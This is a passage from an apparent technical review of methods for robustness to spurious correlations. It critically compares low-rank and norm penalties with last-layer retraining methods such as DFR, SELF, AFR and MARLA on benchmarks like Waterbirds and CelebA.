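Removing the last ±0.1 lowers the nuclear norm by 0.2 but the squared Frobenius norm by only 0.04. The nuclear norm penalty therefore keeps shrinking a weak direction until it reaches zero, which lowers the rank of the matrix. The Frobenius penalty shrinks large entries strongly but has little effect on small ones.

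Both norms also depend on the scale of the features. A network can halve $\Phi$ and double $W$ without changing any prediction, which halves the nuclear norm but not the rank. So the penalties restrict the network only if something else limits $W$, such as weight decay or a short training run.

### The earlier nuclear-norm method

*Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Shi, Ming and colleagues, 2023) had already used the first of the two penalties, the nuclear norm, on its own. The goal was a low-rank representation, but gradient descent cannot minimise rank directly because rank is an integer. The nuclear norm is the closest convex substitute for rank for matrices whose largest singular value is at most one.

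The main hypothesis is that spurious features correlate less with the label than invariant features do. If that holds, a network that has to drop some directions will lose the least accuracy by dropping the spurious ones.

They prove a version of this for a linear model with $r$ invariant features and many spurious ones. Each invariant feature always has the same sign as the label, while each spurious feature has that sign with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$ in the source data and $\tfrac12-\gamma$ in the target data. ERM with an $\ell_2$ penalty uses every feature that correlates with the label. On target data the spurious features outweigh the invariant ones, so accuracy is close to zero. A model restricted to at most $r$ features uses only invariant ones and classifies every target example correctly.

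The proof requires more than $r/\gamma^2$ spurious features. If $r=100$ and $\gamma=0.4$, that means more than 625 features, each agreeing with the label 90% of the time in the source data. This describes a shift in which the spurious information is spread over many directions, each weaker than the invariant features. The result also requires the limit on the number of features to be at most $r$, and nobody knows $r$ for a real dataset.

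Shi and colleagues tested the penalty on the five image datasets of DomainBed, a benchmark in which a model trains on all but one of a dataset's domains and is tested on the one left out. Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 with the nuclear norm gave an average accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 63.3% for ERM. The gain ranged from 0.1 points on PACS to 3.5 on Terra Incognita. Other methods that build on ERM scored higher, including one that averages network weights during training (66.9%). Adding the nuclear norm to that method raised its accuracy to 67.8%.

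They also varied $\lambda$, and accuracy on the unseen domain rose and then fell as the penalty grew. They attribute the rise to a mild penalty removing spurious features, and the fall to a stronger one starting to remove invariant features as well.

### Correlated features and the second penalty

Wen and colleagues argue that the nuclear norm can discard useful features even at moderate strength. If two invariant features are highly correlated, one of them adds little on the source data, so the penalty may remove it. They illustrate this with heat maps for one photograph of a long-tailed jaeger, a waterbird, over land. The model trained with ERM relied on the bird and parts of the background. The model trained with the nuclear norm alone relied mostly on the bird's head, and the one trained with both penalties relied on the head and the wing. A classifier that uses only the head may fail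 when something hides the head.

Their formal argument uses linear regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty in place of the nuclear norm. Suppose two standardised features have correlation $\rho=0.9$ and unpenalised least squares gives them coefficients $\hat\theta_1=0.2$ and $\hat\theta_2=0.8$. With an $\ell_1$ penalty of strength $\lambda_1=0.5$, the coefficients become 0 and 0.48, so the first feature drops out. Adding the term $\tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ with $\lambda_2=0.5$ changes them to 0.14 and 0.24. Sharing the weight between two correlated features lowers the sum of squares, so both stay in the model.

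In general, the weaker feature survives the $\ell_1$ penalty alone if $\lambda_1<(1+\rho)\hat\theta_1$, which is 0.38 here. With both penalties it survives if

$$\lambda_1<\frac{(1+\lambda_2-\rho^2)\,\hat\theta_1+\lambda_2\rho\,\hat\theta_2}{1+\lambda_2-\rho},$$

which is 0.83 here.

This argument has two weaknesses. The first is that the algebra also holds when one of the correlated features is spurious. In the Waterbirds training set, bird type and background have a correlation of 0.87, so the term that preserves a bird's wing can also preserve the background.

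The other is that the nuclear norm treats correlated features differently from the $\ell_1$ penalty. For two centred features of unit length with correlation $\rho$, scaled by non-negative weights $a$ and $b$, the nuclear norm is

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2ab\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

With $\rho=0$ this equals $a+b$, the $\ell_1$ penalty. With $\rho=1$ it equals $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which favours sharing the weight. If this norm replaces the $\ell_1$ penalty in the regression above, with $\lambda_1$ still at 0.5, both features survive without a second term. The nuclear norm can still remove a weak feature, especially one with little correlation to the others. But the proposition of Wen and colleagues establishes this problem for the $\ell_1$ penalty, and the nuclear norm has it to a lesser degree.

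### The synthetic test

Their synthetic experiment also replaces the two norms with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties on a vector of feature weights. It has three source domains and one unseen target domain. Each example has 100 invariant features, 100 features that depend partly on the domain, and 300 spurious features that depend only on the domain. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over 50 trials.

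| Objective | Training data | New source data | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0009 | 29.30 | 63.90 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 0.22 | 3.29 | 12.82 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 0.10 | 3.59 | 13.62 |
| Both penalties | 0.17 | 3.16 | 11.77 |

Most of this improvement comes from reducing ordinary overfitting. With 360 training examples and 500 weights, ERM can fit the training data almost perfectly and still predict poorly on new data from the same domains. Any one of the penalties corrects this. The ratio of target error to source test error was higher with both penalties together (3.7) than with ERM (2.2). Using both penalties lowers target error by about one unit compared with the $\ell_1$ penalty alone, but the reported standard errors are around four on each figure.

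The learned weights show the drawback of the second penalty. With the $\ell_1$ penalty alone, 49% of the weights on invariant features and 68% of those on spurious features were zero. With both penalties, these shares fell to 35% and 56%. The combination kept more of the useful features but also more of the spurious ones, as expected from the regression algebra.

### Results on the benchmarks

Wen and colleagues then added ElRep to five training methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Four use group labels: upweighting, subsampling, Group DRO and progressive data expansion (PDE), which starts with a group-balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text. Each table cell gives the accuracy in per cent without and with ElRep, averaged over three random seeds.

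| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 → 79.8 | 97.1 → 89.5 | 45.0 → 52.6 | 94.8 → 95.5 | 58.2 → 60.5 | 92.2 → 91.5 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 → 89.1 | 95.1 → 92.5 | 83.3 → 90.2 | 92.9 → 92.4 | – | – |
| Subsampling | 86.9 → 88.7 | 89.2 → 90.8 | 86.1 → 89.6 | 91.3 → 91.1 | 64.7 → 70.8 | 83.7 → 82.1 |
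| Group DRO | 86.7 → 88.8 | 93.2 → 92.9 | 86.3 → 91.4 | 90.5 → 92.8 | 69.4 → 70.5 | 89.6 → 79.0 |
| PDE | 90.3 → 90.4 | 92.4 → 91.6 | 91.0 → 91.4 | 92.0 → 92.4 | 71.5 → 71.7 | 86.3 → 80.7 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons. The gains are large for ERM on Waterbirds and for upweighting and Group DRO on CelebA, but those for PDE are at most 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from noise with three seeds. Wen and colleagues kept the published code and hyperparameters, added the penalties and tuned $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, but they did not rerun the baselines and took all the figures without ElRep from other papers. Some of the difference between the two figures in a cell may therefore arise because different labs ran the experiments.

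The ablations are more informative because they compare runs by the same researchers. The next table gives worst-group accuracy with each penalty alone and with both. For ERM, it also includes weight decay, here an $\ell_2$ penalty on the final classifier's weights.

| Method and dataset | Frobenius only | Nuclear only | Both (ElRep) | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Waterbirds | 78.0 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
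| ERM, CelebA | 43.9 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 44.8 |
| Upweighting, CelebA | 89.4 | 89.7 | 90.2 | – |
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.8 | – |
| Group DRO, CelebA | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.4 | – |

On Waterbirds, ordinary weight decay came within 0.9 points of ElRep, so ElRep's improvement of 9.8 points over the copied ERM baseline is weak evidence for these particular penalties. In most of the other rows, each penalty alone did almost as well as the combination. The nuclear norm did better than the Frobenius norm in ten of the fourteen settings, usually by less than a point. Since the Frobenius penalty shrinks features without favouring low rank, most of the gain does not seem to come from low rank.

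General regularisation explains part of the pattern, because upweighting and Group DRO need a limit on how closely the network fits its training data, and shrinking the features provides one.

ERM on CelebA is the exception. Neither the low-rank penalty nor weight decay alone improved on the copied baseline of 45.0%, but the combination reached 52.6%. This is the best evidence that combining the two norms has an effect that neither has alone. However, it depends on three seeds, and the single-norm results have reported margins of ±4.0 and ±4.7 points.

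In a further experiment on CelebA, increasing either $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$ raised accuracy for both blond groups, men and women, and lowered it for both groups without blond hair. A gender shortcut does not harm blond women, because most blond people in the dataset are women. When Wen and colleagues cut the two groups without blond hair to about 1% of their size, the trend reversed. The penalties therefore seem to shift predictions towards the rarer class, as class balancing does. This can raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA even if the network relies on gender as much as before.

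### Whether ElRep needs group labels

The penalty itself does not require group labels, since both norms depend only on the features of a batch. Wen and colleagues list this independence from group information as their first contribution, but Yunis writes that the penalty "requires group labels" and places it among the methods that use information about the downstream domain. Shi and colleagues show that a programmer can add the nuclear norm to an existing training loop in two lines of code, and doing so requires no annotation beyond the class labels.

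The published results for ElRep depend on group labels. The highest worst-group accuracies (90.4% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 71.7% on CivilComments) all come from methods that use group labels during training. Even for ERM, Wen and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, so ERM with ElRep needs group labels on validation data. Nobody has measured how well it would do without them.

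The version without group labels in training is also much weaker, reaching 52.6% on CelebA compared with 90.2% for upweighting with ElRep. It scored below the plain ERM baselines of Idrissi and colleagues, which used the same kind of model selection and reached 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds.

The DomainBed experiments are a cleaner test of how the penalty performs without downstream information. Shi and colleagues used no domain labels in the penalty and chose models by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The average gain of 1.7 points is modest, but it required no knowledge of the target domain or of any subgroup.

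### The cost to average accuracy

ElRep lowered average accuracy in ten of Wen and colleagues' fourteen comparisons, although they claim that it sacrifices very little overall performance. The largest losses were 10.6 points for Group DRO on CivilComments, 7.6 for ERM on Waterbirds and 5.6 for PDE on CivilComments. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments rose by only 1.1 points.

The penalties may not have caused the fall from 97.1% to 89.5% on Waterbirds. In the same set of experiments, ERM with weight decay alone averaged 89.7%, and the two single-norm versions averaged 89.0% and 89.6%. Something these runs share, such as the stopping rule, probably accounts for much of the gap. The method of averaging could also matter, since a plain average over the Waterbirds test set gives more weight to birds on mismatched backgrounds than an average weighted by training proportions, and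 is usually lower. ElRep's average was 0.2 points below that of weight decay on Waterbirds and 0.3 points below on CelebA, which does support the claim. CivilComments has no weight-decay control, so it is unknown how much the penalties reduce average accuracy there.

The theoretical support for the claim is narrower than the claim itself. The theorem assumes that labels follow a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and it replaces the two norms with penalties on regression coefficients. It bounds the squared prediction error on the source distribution by terms of order

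$$\frac{\sigma R\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}}{\sqrt{nT}}+\frac{\kappa^4R^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{nT},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $T$ is the number of source domains, $n$ the number of examples in each, $\sigma$ the noise level, $R$ the $\ell_1$ norm of the true coefficients, $\Sigma$ a bound on the covariance of the inputs and $\kappa$ a bound on how heavy their tails are. With enough data the error goes to zero, provided that the penalties weaken at the right rate as the data grow.

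This guarantees good predictions on source data if the linear model is correct. It does not compare ElRep with ERM on a finite sample or cover target data, which Wen and colleagues leave to future work. The linear model also does not account for the source accuracy lost by removing a spurious but useful predictor.

### Evidence that low rank increases bias

Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about low rank. They measured the effective rank of the last-layer representation, defined as the entropy of its normalised singular values:

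$$-\sum_i\bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i,\qquad \bar\sigma_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k\sigma_k}.$$

For the small matrix above, with singular values 2 and 2, the effective rank is $\log 2\approx0.69$. It drops to zero when the background column disappears. Unlike the nuclear norm, it does not change when all the features shrink by the same factor.

They trained networks on coloured handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a type of image corruption that correlated with the class. The stronger the spurious correlation in the training data, the lower the effective rank. This alone does not show that low rank causes bias, so they also lowered the rank deliberately. Their penalty rewards correlation between different features: with $C_{ij}$ for the correlation between features $i$ and $j$ across a batch, they add a multiple of

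$$-\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^2$$

to the loss.

One experiment used coloured digits in which the colour matched the digit in 60% of the training images. With ordinary training, accuracy was 99.5% on test images whose colour matched the digit and 97.8% on the rest. With the rank penalty, accuracy was 96.3% and 38.2%, respectively. On Waterbirds, too, a stronger penalty reduced accuracy mainly in the groups whose background did not match the type of bird.

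Park and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the representations of a network trained on more strongly biased digits. The decoder recovered both the digit and the colour when the network was trained without the penalty, but with the penalty the digits became blurred and often changed into the digit that usually had that colour. The penalised representation had lost information about shape that refitting the final classifier could not have fully restored.

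They use this effect to train a deliberately biased network. As in JTT, the examples this network misclassifies stand in for the minority groups. On Waterbirds, 55% of the images that the rank-penalised network misclassified belonged to minority groups, and it misclassified 55% of all minority-group images. For JTT's first network, both figures were 49%.

Their full method, DeFund, trains two image encoders without labels, a normal one and one that the rank penalty makes biased. It then fits a linear classifier on the biased encoder. The examples this classifier gets wrong receive more weight when DeFund trains another classifier on the normal encoder. In the experiment on UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, the task was to predict gender, and age was the spurious attribute. The table gives accuracy on examples that contradict the spurious correlation.

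| Training procedure | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Normal encoder | 36.4 |
| Encoder with rank penalty | 26.6 |
| Normal encoder, upweighting its own mistakes | 53.0 |
| DeFund: normal encoder, upweighting the biased encoder's mistakes | 59.5 |

The rank penalty lowered accuracy when the network itself made the predictions, but helped when the network's errors were used as a guide. The absolute figures are probably too high, because Park and colleagues used accuracy on the test data to choose which models to report.

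### When a low-rank penalty should help

Both sets of results can be right because the penalties differ. The rank penalty used by Park and colleagues pushes all features towards a single shared direction, whatever the size of the features. ElRep adds a small multiple of two norms that a network can also lower by shrinking its features. When Park and colleagues tried a nuclear norm in DeFund, it worked less well as a source of bias. Accuracy on the same UTKFace examples was 53.9%, barely above the 53.0% obtained without a biased encoder. The nuclear norm also showed no consistent relation to the strength of the spurious correlation. A mild nuclear-norm penalty may therefore have little of the rank penalty's effect. Shi and colleagues found that accuracy fell at high values of $\lambda$, which suggests that the harm grows with the strength of the penalty.

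The coloured digits also show that the hypothesis behind the nuclear-norm method is not sufficient for the method to work. Shape identified the digit in essentially every image and colour matched in only 60%, so shape, the invariant feature, had the higher correlation with the label. The rank penalty still removed much of the information about shape. Which features a low-rank layer retains seems to depend on how easily a network can learn and represent them, as well as on how well they predict the label. Colour is easy to learn from raw pixels, while shape requires many intermediate features. Starting from a pretrained network might reduce this disadvantage, since it already has features for shape, but Park and colleagues' Waterbirds network was pretrained and still became more biased.

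A low-rank penalty is most likely to help when the spurious information is spread over many weak directions, as in the proof by Shi and colleagues. Differences in photographic style or equipment between domains might have this form. The penalty is also more likely to help if it is mild and the network already represents the invariant features well. A task with many classes needs more directions, so the same penalty could remove useful features sooner. In the DomainBed experiments, the representations of DomainNet (345 classes) had about twice the numerical rank of those of VLCS (five classes).

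Group labels can help create favourable conditions where they do not exist naturally. In a Waterbirds batch drawn in proportion to the training set, the background predicts the label well. It is also correlated with the bird, so by the formula for two correlated features, adding a weak background feature increases the nuclear norm about half as much as adding an uncorrelated one. In a batch with equal numbers from every group, the background has no correlation with the label or the bird. Adding the feature then increases the norm by the full amount and does not reduce the loss on its own, so the penalty can remove it with little increase in the loss. This may be one reason why ElRep works best when combined with methods that balance the groups.

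When the spurious and invariant features are completely correlated in the source data, balancing is impossible and the source loss cannot favour the invariant feature. A low-rank penalty will then tend to keep whichever feature is easier to represent, which is probably the digit in the stacked digits and photographs. Yunis proposes defining simplicity bias as low-rank bias, and by that definition a rank penalty would strengthen the simplicity bias that causes the problem.

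## Refitting the last layer on a small labelled sample

Last-layer retraining changes only the final classifier, unlike a low-rank penalty, which changes the representation during training. If an ERM network already computes features for both the bird and the background, a small labelled sample may be enough to determine how to weight them.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, carry out Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) in three steps:

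1. Train a network on the source data with ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the final linear classifier and freeze the rest of the network.
3. Compute the last-layer representation $z_i=\Phi(x_i)$ of every example in a held-out sample $\hat{\mathcal D}$ with equally large groups, and fit a new classifier to these representations by logistic regression.

For two classes with labels $y_i=\pm1$, the third step minimises

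$$\frac{1}{|\hat{\mathcal D}|}\sum_{i\in\hat{\mathcal D}}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1 .$$

The sample is small compared with the number of features (2,048 in a ResNet-50), so the $\ell_1$ penalty sets many weights to zero. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only hyperparameter. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the classifier ten times on different random balanced subsets and average the weights.

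Suppose the representation has one feature that is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another that is +1 for water and −1 for land. If ERM gives them weights of 1 and 1.5, a waterbird on land scores $1-1.5=-0.5$ and the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced sample the background does not predict the label, so logistic regression gives the background feature a weight near zero, and the bird feature determines the output.

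In the benchmark experiments, the balanced sample comes from the validation split, though some accounts describe it as test data. The test images are not used in the fit. Kirichenko and colleagues keep every validation example from the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) report in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that the Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background, 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, so the balanced sample has 532 images. In CelebA the smallest validation group is 182 blond men, which gives a sample of 728, but finding those men requires gender labels for all 3,056 blond people in the validation set.

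The balanced validation set in Waterbirds is in effect a labelled sample of target data, so the confusion is understandable there. In CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, the validation set is as skewed as the training set, and balancing it depends entirely on group labels.

The next table gives the results Kirichenko and colleagues report, in per cent. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

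| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | DFR, worst group | Average accuracy, ERM → DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

Without group labels on the training set, DFR comes close to Group DRO on three of the datasets and trails it by three points on MultiNLI. However, DFR fits parameters on the validation data, while Group DRO uses that data only for tuning. On Waterbirds this gives DFR several hundred extra images from the target distribution. SSA, which predicts missing group labels, receives the same information as DFR. It scored higher than DFR on CelebA and MultiNLI and lower on the other two datasets.

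Kirichenko and colleagues found that fitting the new classifier on training data gave clearly worse results than fitting it on held-out data, probably because the network has already fitted its few minority training images and their features no longer show how it treats new ones. They also call it "hugely important" to subsample the groups instead of sampling them with equal probability. That seems too strong, since LaBonte and colleagues used equal-probability sampling in their own implementation and came within about three points of the published DFR scores on all four benchmarks.

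### What ERM features contain

DFR can work only if the frozen features include the invariant ones. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

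| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% agreement | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% agreement | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% agreement | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

With the background removed, every network recognised the birds almost equally well, including the one trained without mismatched backgrounds. The 38.4% figure depends on training details, since ERM scored only 7.0% on Waterbirds-CC.

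Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to predict the background and the bird was the spurious feature. With 95% agreement between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. The network relied on the bird, which counts against the idea that backgrounds are always easier for networks to learn. They also found that the network's output for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This helps explain why changing linear weights is enough to suppress the background.

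The networks in these experiments started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many birds. Some of the bird features probably came from pretraining and survived training on Waterbirds. A second set of experiments avoids pretraining by training a small ResNet-20 from random weights on stacked images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. The top half is again a zero or a one. The bottom half, which determines the label, shows a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset.

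When the top digit predicted 95% or 99% of the training labels, a linear classifier fitted to the frozen features on balanced data was nearly as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone, for all three kinds of image. When the top digit predicted every training label, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 0%. Refitting still gave high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

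A control experiment makes the results under complete correlation less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, then refitted the last layer on balanced images with both halves. These networks reached 92.5% accuracy on the bottom digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the cars and trucks. For clothes and vehicles, this about matched training on the complete images under complete correlation. The features that separated coats from dresses may therefore have been general-purpose edge and shape detectors learned from digits. Below 100% correlation, training on the complete images gave better results than the control on all three datasets, so a few counterexamples seem to make the network learn the harder feature.

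In a later study, Izmailov and colleagues found that ERM features are highly competitive with those that specialised methods such as Group DRO learn. If so, much of Group DRO's advantage over ERM lies in the final classifier, and a method that needs less compute can reproduce it.

### Retraining without group labels

LaBonte and colleagues tested how much DFR's success depends on balanced groups. They started from a balanced sample and replaced part of the worst group with examples of the same class from the other group. For CelebA, the balanced sample had 92 people per group. When they kept 25% of the worst group, the sample had 23 blond men, 161 blond women and 92 people in each of the other two groups. Averaged over the four benchmarks, keeping 25% gave 67% of the gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM that the fully balanced sample gave.

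They then dropped the group labels and sampled equally from each class. The table compares this with other procedures, again by worst-group accuracy in per cent. The retrained classifiers use half of the validation set. CivilComments is divided into four coarse groups here, so its scores are not comparable with those in the DFR table above, where Kirichenko and colleagues used sixteen overlapping groups.

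| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Retraining, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Retraining, balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR (balanced groups) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Balancing the classes was enough on Waterbirds and CivilComments but left a gap of 13 points on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so class balancing cannot help there.

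Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) narrows the gap by choosing which held-out examples to use. It picks the $n$ examples on which the ERM network's predicted class probabilities differ most from those of a copy saved earlier in training. Someone then labels only these examples, and the last layer continues training from its existing weights on a class-balanced stream of them. This needs as few as 20 class labels, and under 3% of the held-out set's labels. LaBonte and colleagues found that the worst group made up a larger share of the selected examples than of the held-out set. However, choosing examples at random also gave 80.2% on CelebA and 80.5% on CivilComments, so the selection method accounts for only part of the improvement. SELF also needs a small set of group labels to choose its hyperparameters.

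Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps all the held-out examples and weights them. As Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe it, the held-out set comes from the training distribution and example $i$ receives the weight

$$\omega_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\hat p_i)}{\sum_j\beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma\hat p_j)},$$

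where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class $y$, and $\gamma\ge0$ controls how strongly the weights favour errors. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for waterbirds on water and 0.05 for waterbirds on land. With $\gamma=3.3$, each waterbird on land gets about 19 times the weight of each waterbird on water, which offsets the 19-to-1 ratio between the two groups in the training set. The formula needs no group labels, but choosing a suitable $\gamma$ usually does.

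### Why last-layer retraining works

LaBonte and colleagues also split a dataset at random, trained a network on 95% of it with balanced classes, and retrained the last layer with balanced classes on the other 5%. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over training on all the data, except on MultiNLI. They called the improvement a "free lunch". Its source was unclear, because both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

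Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean. Majority groups would dominate these means and bias the classifier. Held-out examples do not collapse this way, so refitting on them with gradient descent might produce a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more evenly.

To measure collapse, they compared the covariance of features within classes, $\Sigma_A$, with the covariance between class means, $\Sigma_R$:

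$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes and $\Sigma_R^{\dagger}$ is a pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would make this zero. It did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten. The margin explanation did no better. The correlation between a group's smallest margin on the held-out set and its test accuracy ranged from −0.14 to 0.53, and the refitted classifier was still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the normal number of steps.

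Their next experiment varied the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, with the total amount of data fixed. The baselines were ERM networks trained on both sets together. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it made the network worse when the held-out set was less balanced. A classifier refitted at a given ratio scored about the same as a network trained entirely at that ratio, and the two scores had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. This also supports the claim that ERM features are adequate, because features learned from badly imbalanced data allowed nearly the same final accuracy.

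Retraining on a sample from the training distribution never clearly beat ERM when the benchmarks kept their natural group ratios and the classes were not balanced. Hill and colleagues conclude that the gains from retraining come mainly from better group balance in the held-out set. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues had refitted the classifier on validation images with balanced backgrounds. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had trained the original network by sampling the classes equally, which can lower its worst-group accuracy and so leave more room for retraining to improve it. AFR balances the groups indirectly through its weights.

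This explanation covers most of the results but not all. LaBonte and colleagues also report an improvement on Waterbirds when both parts of the split came from the training set, so balanced validation images cannot be the cause. Hill and colleagues found a few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments in which retraining beat every ERM version by at least one standard deviation, and they suggest that it may matter which examples are in the held-out set. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so exact balance is not always best.

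Retraining is still useful under this explanation, because balancing a small held-out set is easier than balancing the whole training set. Class-balanced retraining recovered the accuracy of the best class-balanced network even when the original network had used a poor balancing method. But setting data aside for the last layer brings no reliable gain without a way to improve the balance.

### A correction limited to a few directions

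A full refit can change the classifier along every feature, which is risky when the sample is small and a few errors carry most of the weight. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, restrict the change to a low-dimensional subspace. Their method, MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation), trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and uses the other 20% for the correction:

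1. Give each held-out example a weight $\mu_i\propto\exp(\gamma(1-p_i))$, where $p_i$ is the network's probability for the correct class. After normalisation, these are the AFR weights without the class factor.
2. Compute the weighted covariance of the representations, $\Sigma_w=\sum_i\mu_i(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top$, where $\bar z$ is their weighted mean.
3. Take the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $V_k$.
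4. Add a correction to the original outputs $f(x)$ and train only the matrix $A$, starting from zero:

$$f_{\mathrm{MARLA}}(x)=f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top\Phi(x).$$

With $k=10$ and two classes, $A$ has 20 entries, compared with 4,096 weights in the last layer of a ResNet-50. The low-rank constraint applies only to the change in the classifier, so unlike a penalty on the representation during training, it does not remove features from the network.

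In a synthetic task where $K$ minority groups each needed a different direction, worst-group accuracy recovered only when the rank $k$ reached $K$. Using the main directions of the unweighted covariance did not help at any rank, because these mostly reflected variation within the majority. On real data, Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA with a version that updated the whole classifier. MARLA had higher worst-group accuracy on all five datasets in the comparison, including Waterbirds (90.1% against 82.0%) and the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert (75.3% against 56.4%).

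MARLA was tested with three levels of group knowledge, which determined how hyperparameters were chosen. With no group knowledge, they were chosen by worst-class accuracy, and MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. With partial knowledge, they were chosen by worst-group accuracy over groups defined by one known attribute, though the test also included other groups. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of these nine settings. With full knowledge, they were chosen by worst-group accuracy over all the groups in the test, and other methods did better on some datasets. On MultiNLI, for example, AFR reached 73.4% and MARLA 69.6%.

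The experiments also show how much earlier methods gain from group labels during model selection. The original JTT paper tuned the method on group labels and reported 81.1% on CelebA, but JTT scored 48.3% here without them. On GRACE, a registry of heart patients, AFR scored 52.7% without group knowledge, far below ERM's 93.3%. SELF scored 43.6% on CelebA, down from the 83.9% that LaBonte and colleagues reported. A competing team reran these methods, in some cases on different data splits, so tuning may not explain the whole decline.

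*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles* (DPE), a 2025 method by To and colleagues, replaces the single linear classifier with an ensemble that has several prototypes per class. A prototype is a learned reference point in feature space, and an input gets the class whose prototypes it lies closest to. With several prototypes per class, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land can each have one nearby. Gourabathina and colleagues quote published DPE scores obtained without group labels in training or validation. The table compares the two methods' worst-group accuracy (%) in this setting.

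| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPE | 91.0 | 81.9 | 69.9 | 69.3 |
| MARLA | 90.1 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 69.7 |

The differences are small. Both methods still depend on class labels, because model selection uses worst-class accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, this selection also uses downstream information, because the validation backgrounds are balanced.

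### Project and Probe

All these methods aim for one classifier that works in every group. *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that different target distributions may need different classifiers, and that a few labelled examples are available from each. Refitting a weight for every feature on so few labels is likely to overfit, so the method first uses the plentiful source data to reduce the number of weights to refit.

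It starts from a frozen pretrained network $f$ that maps an input to $D$ features, for example 1,024. The projection step learns $d$ directions one after another. Each predicts the source labels as well as possible while staying orthogonal to all the earlier ones:

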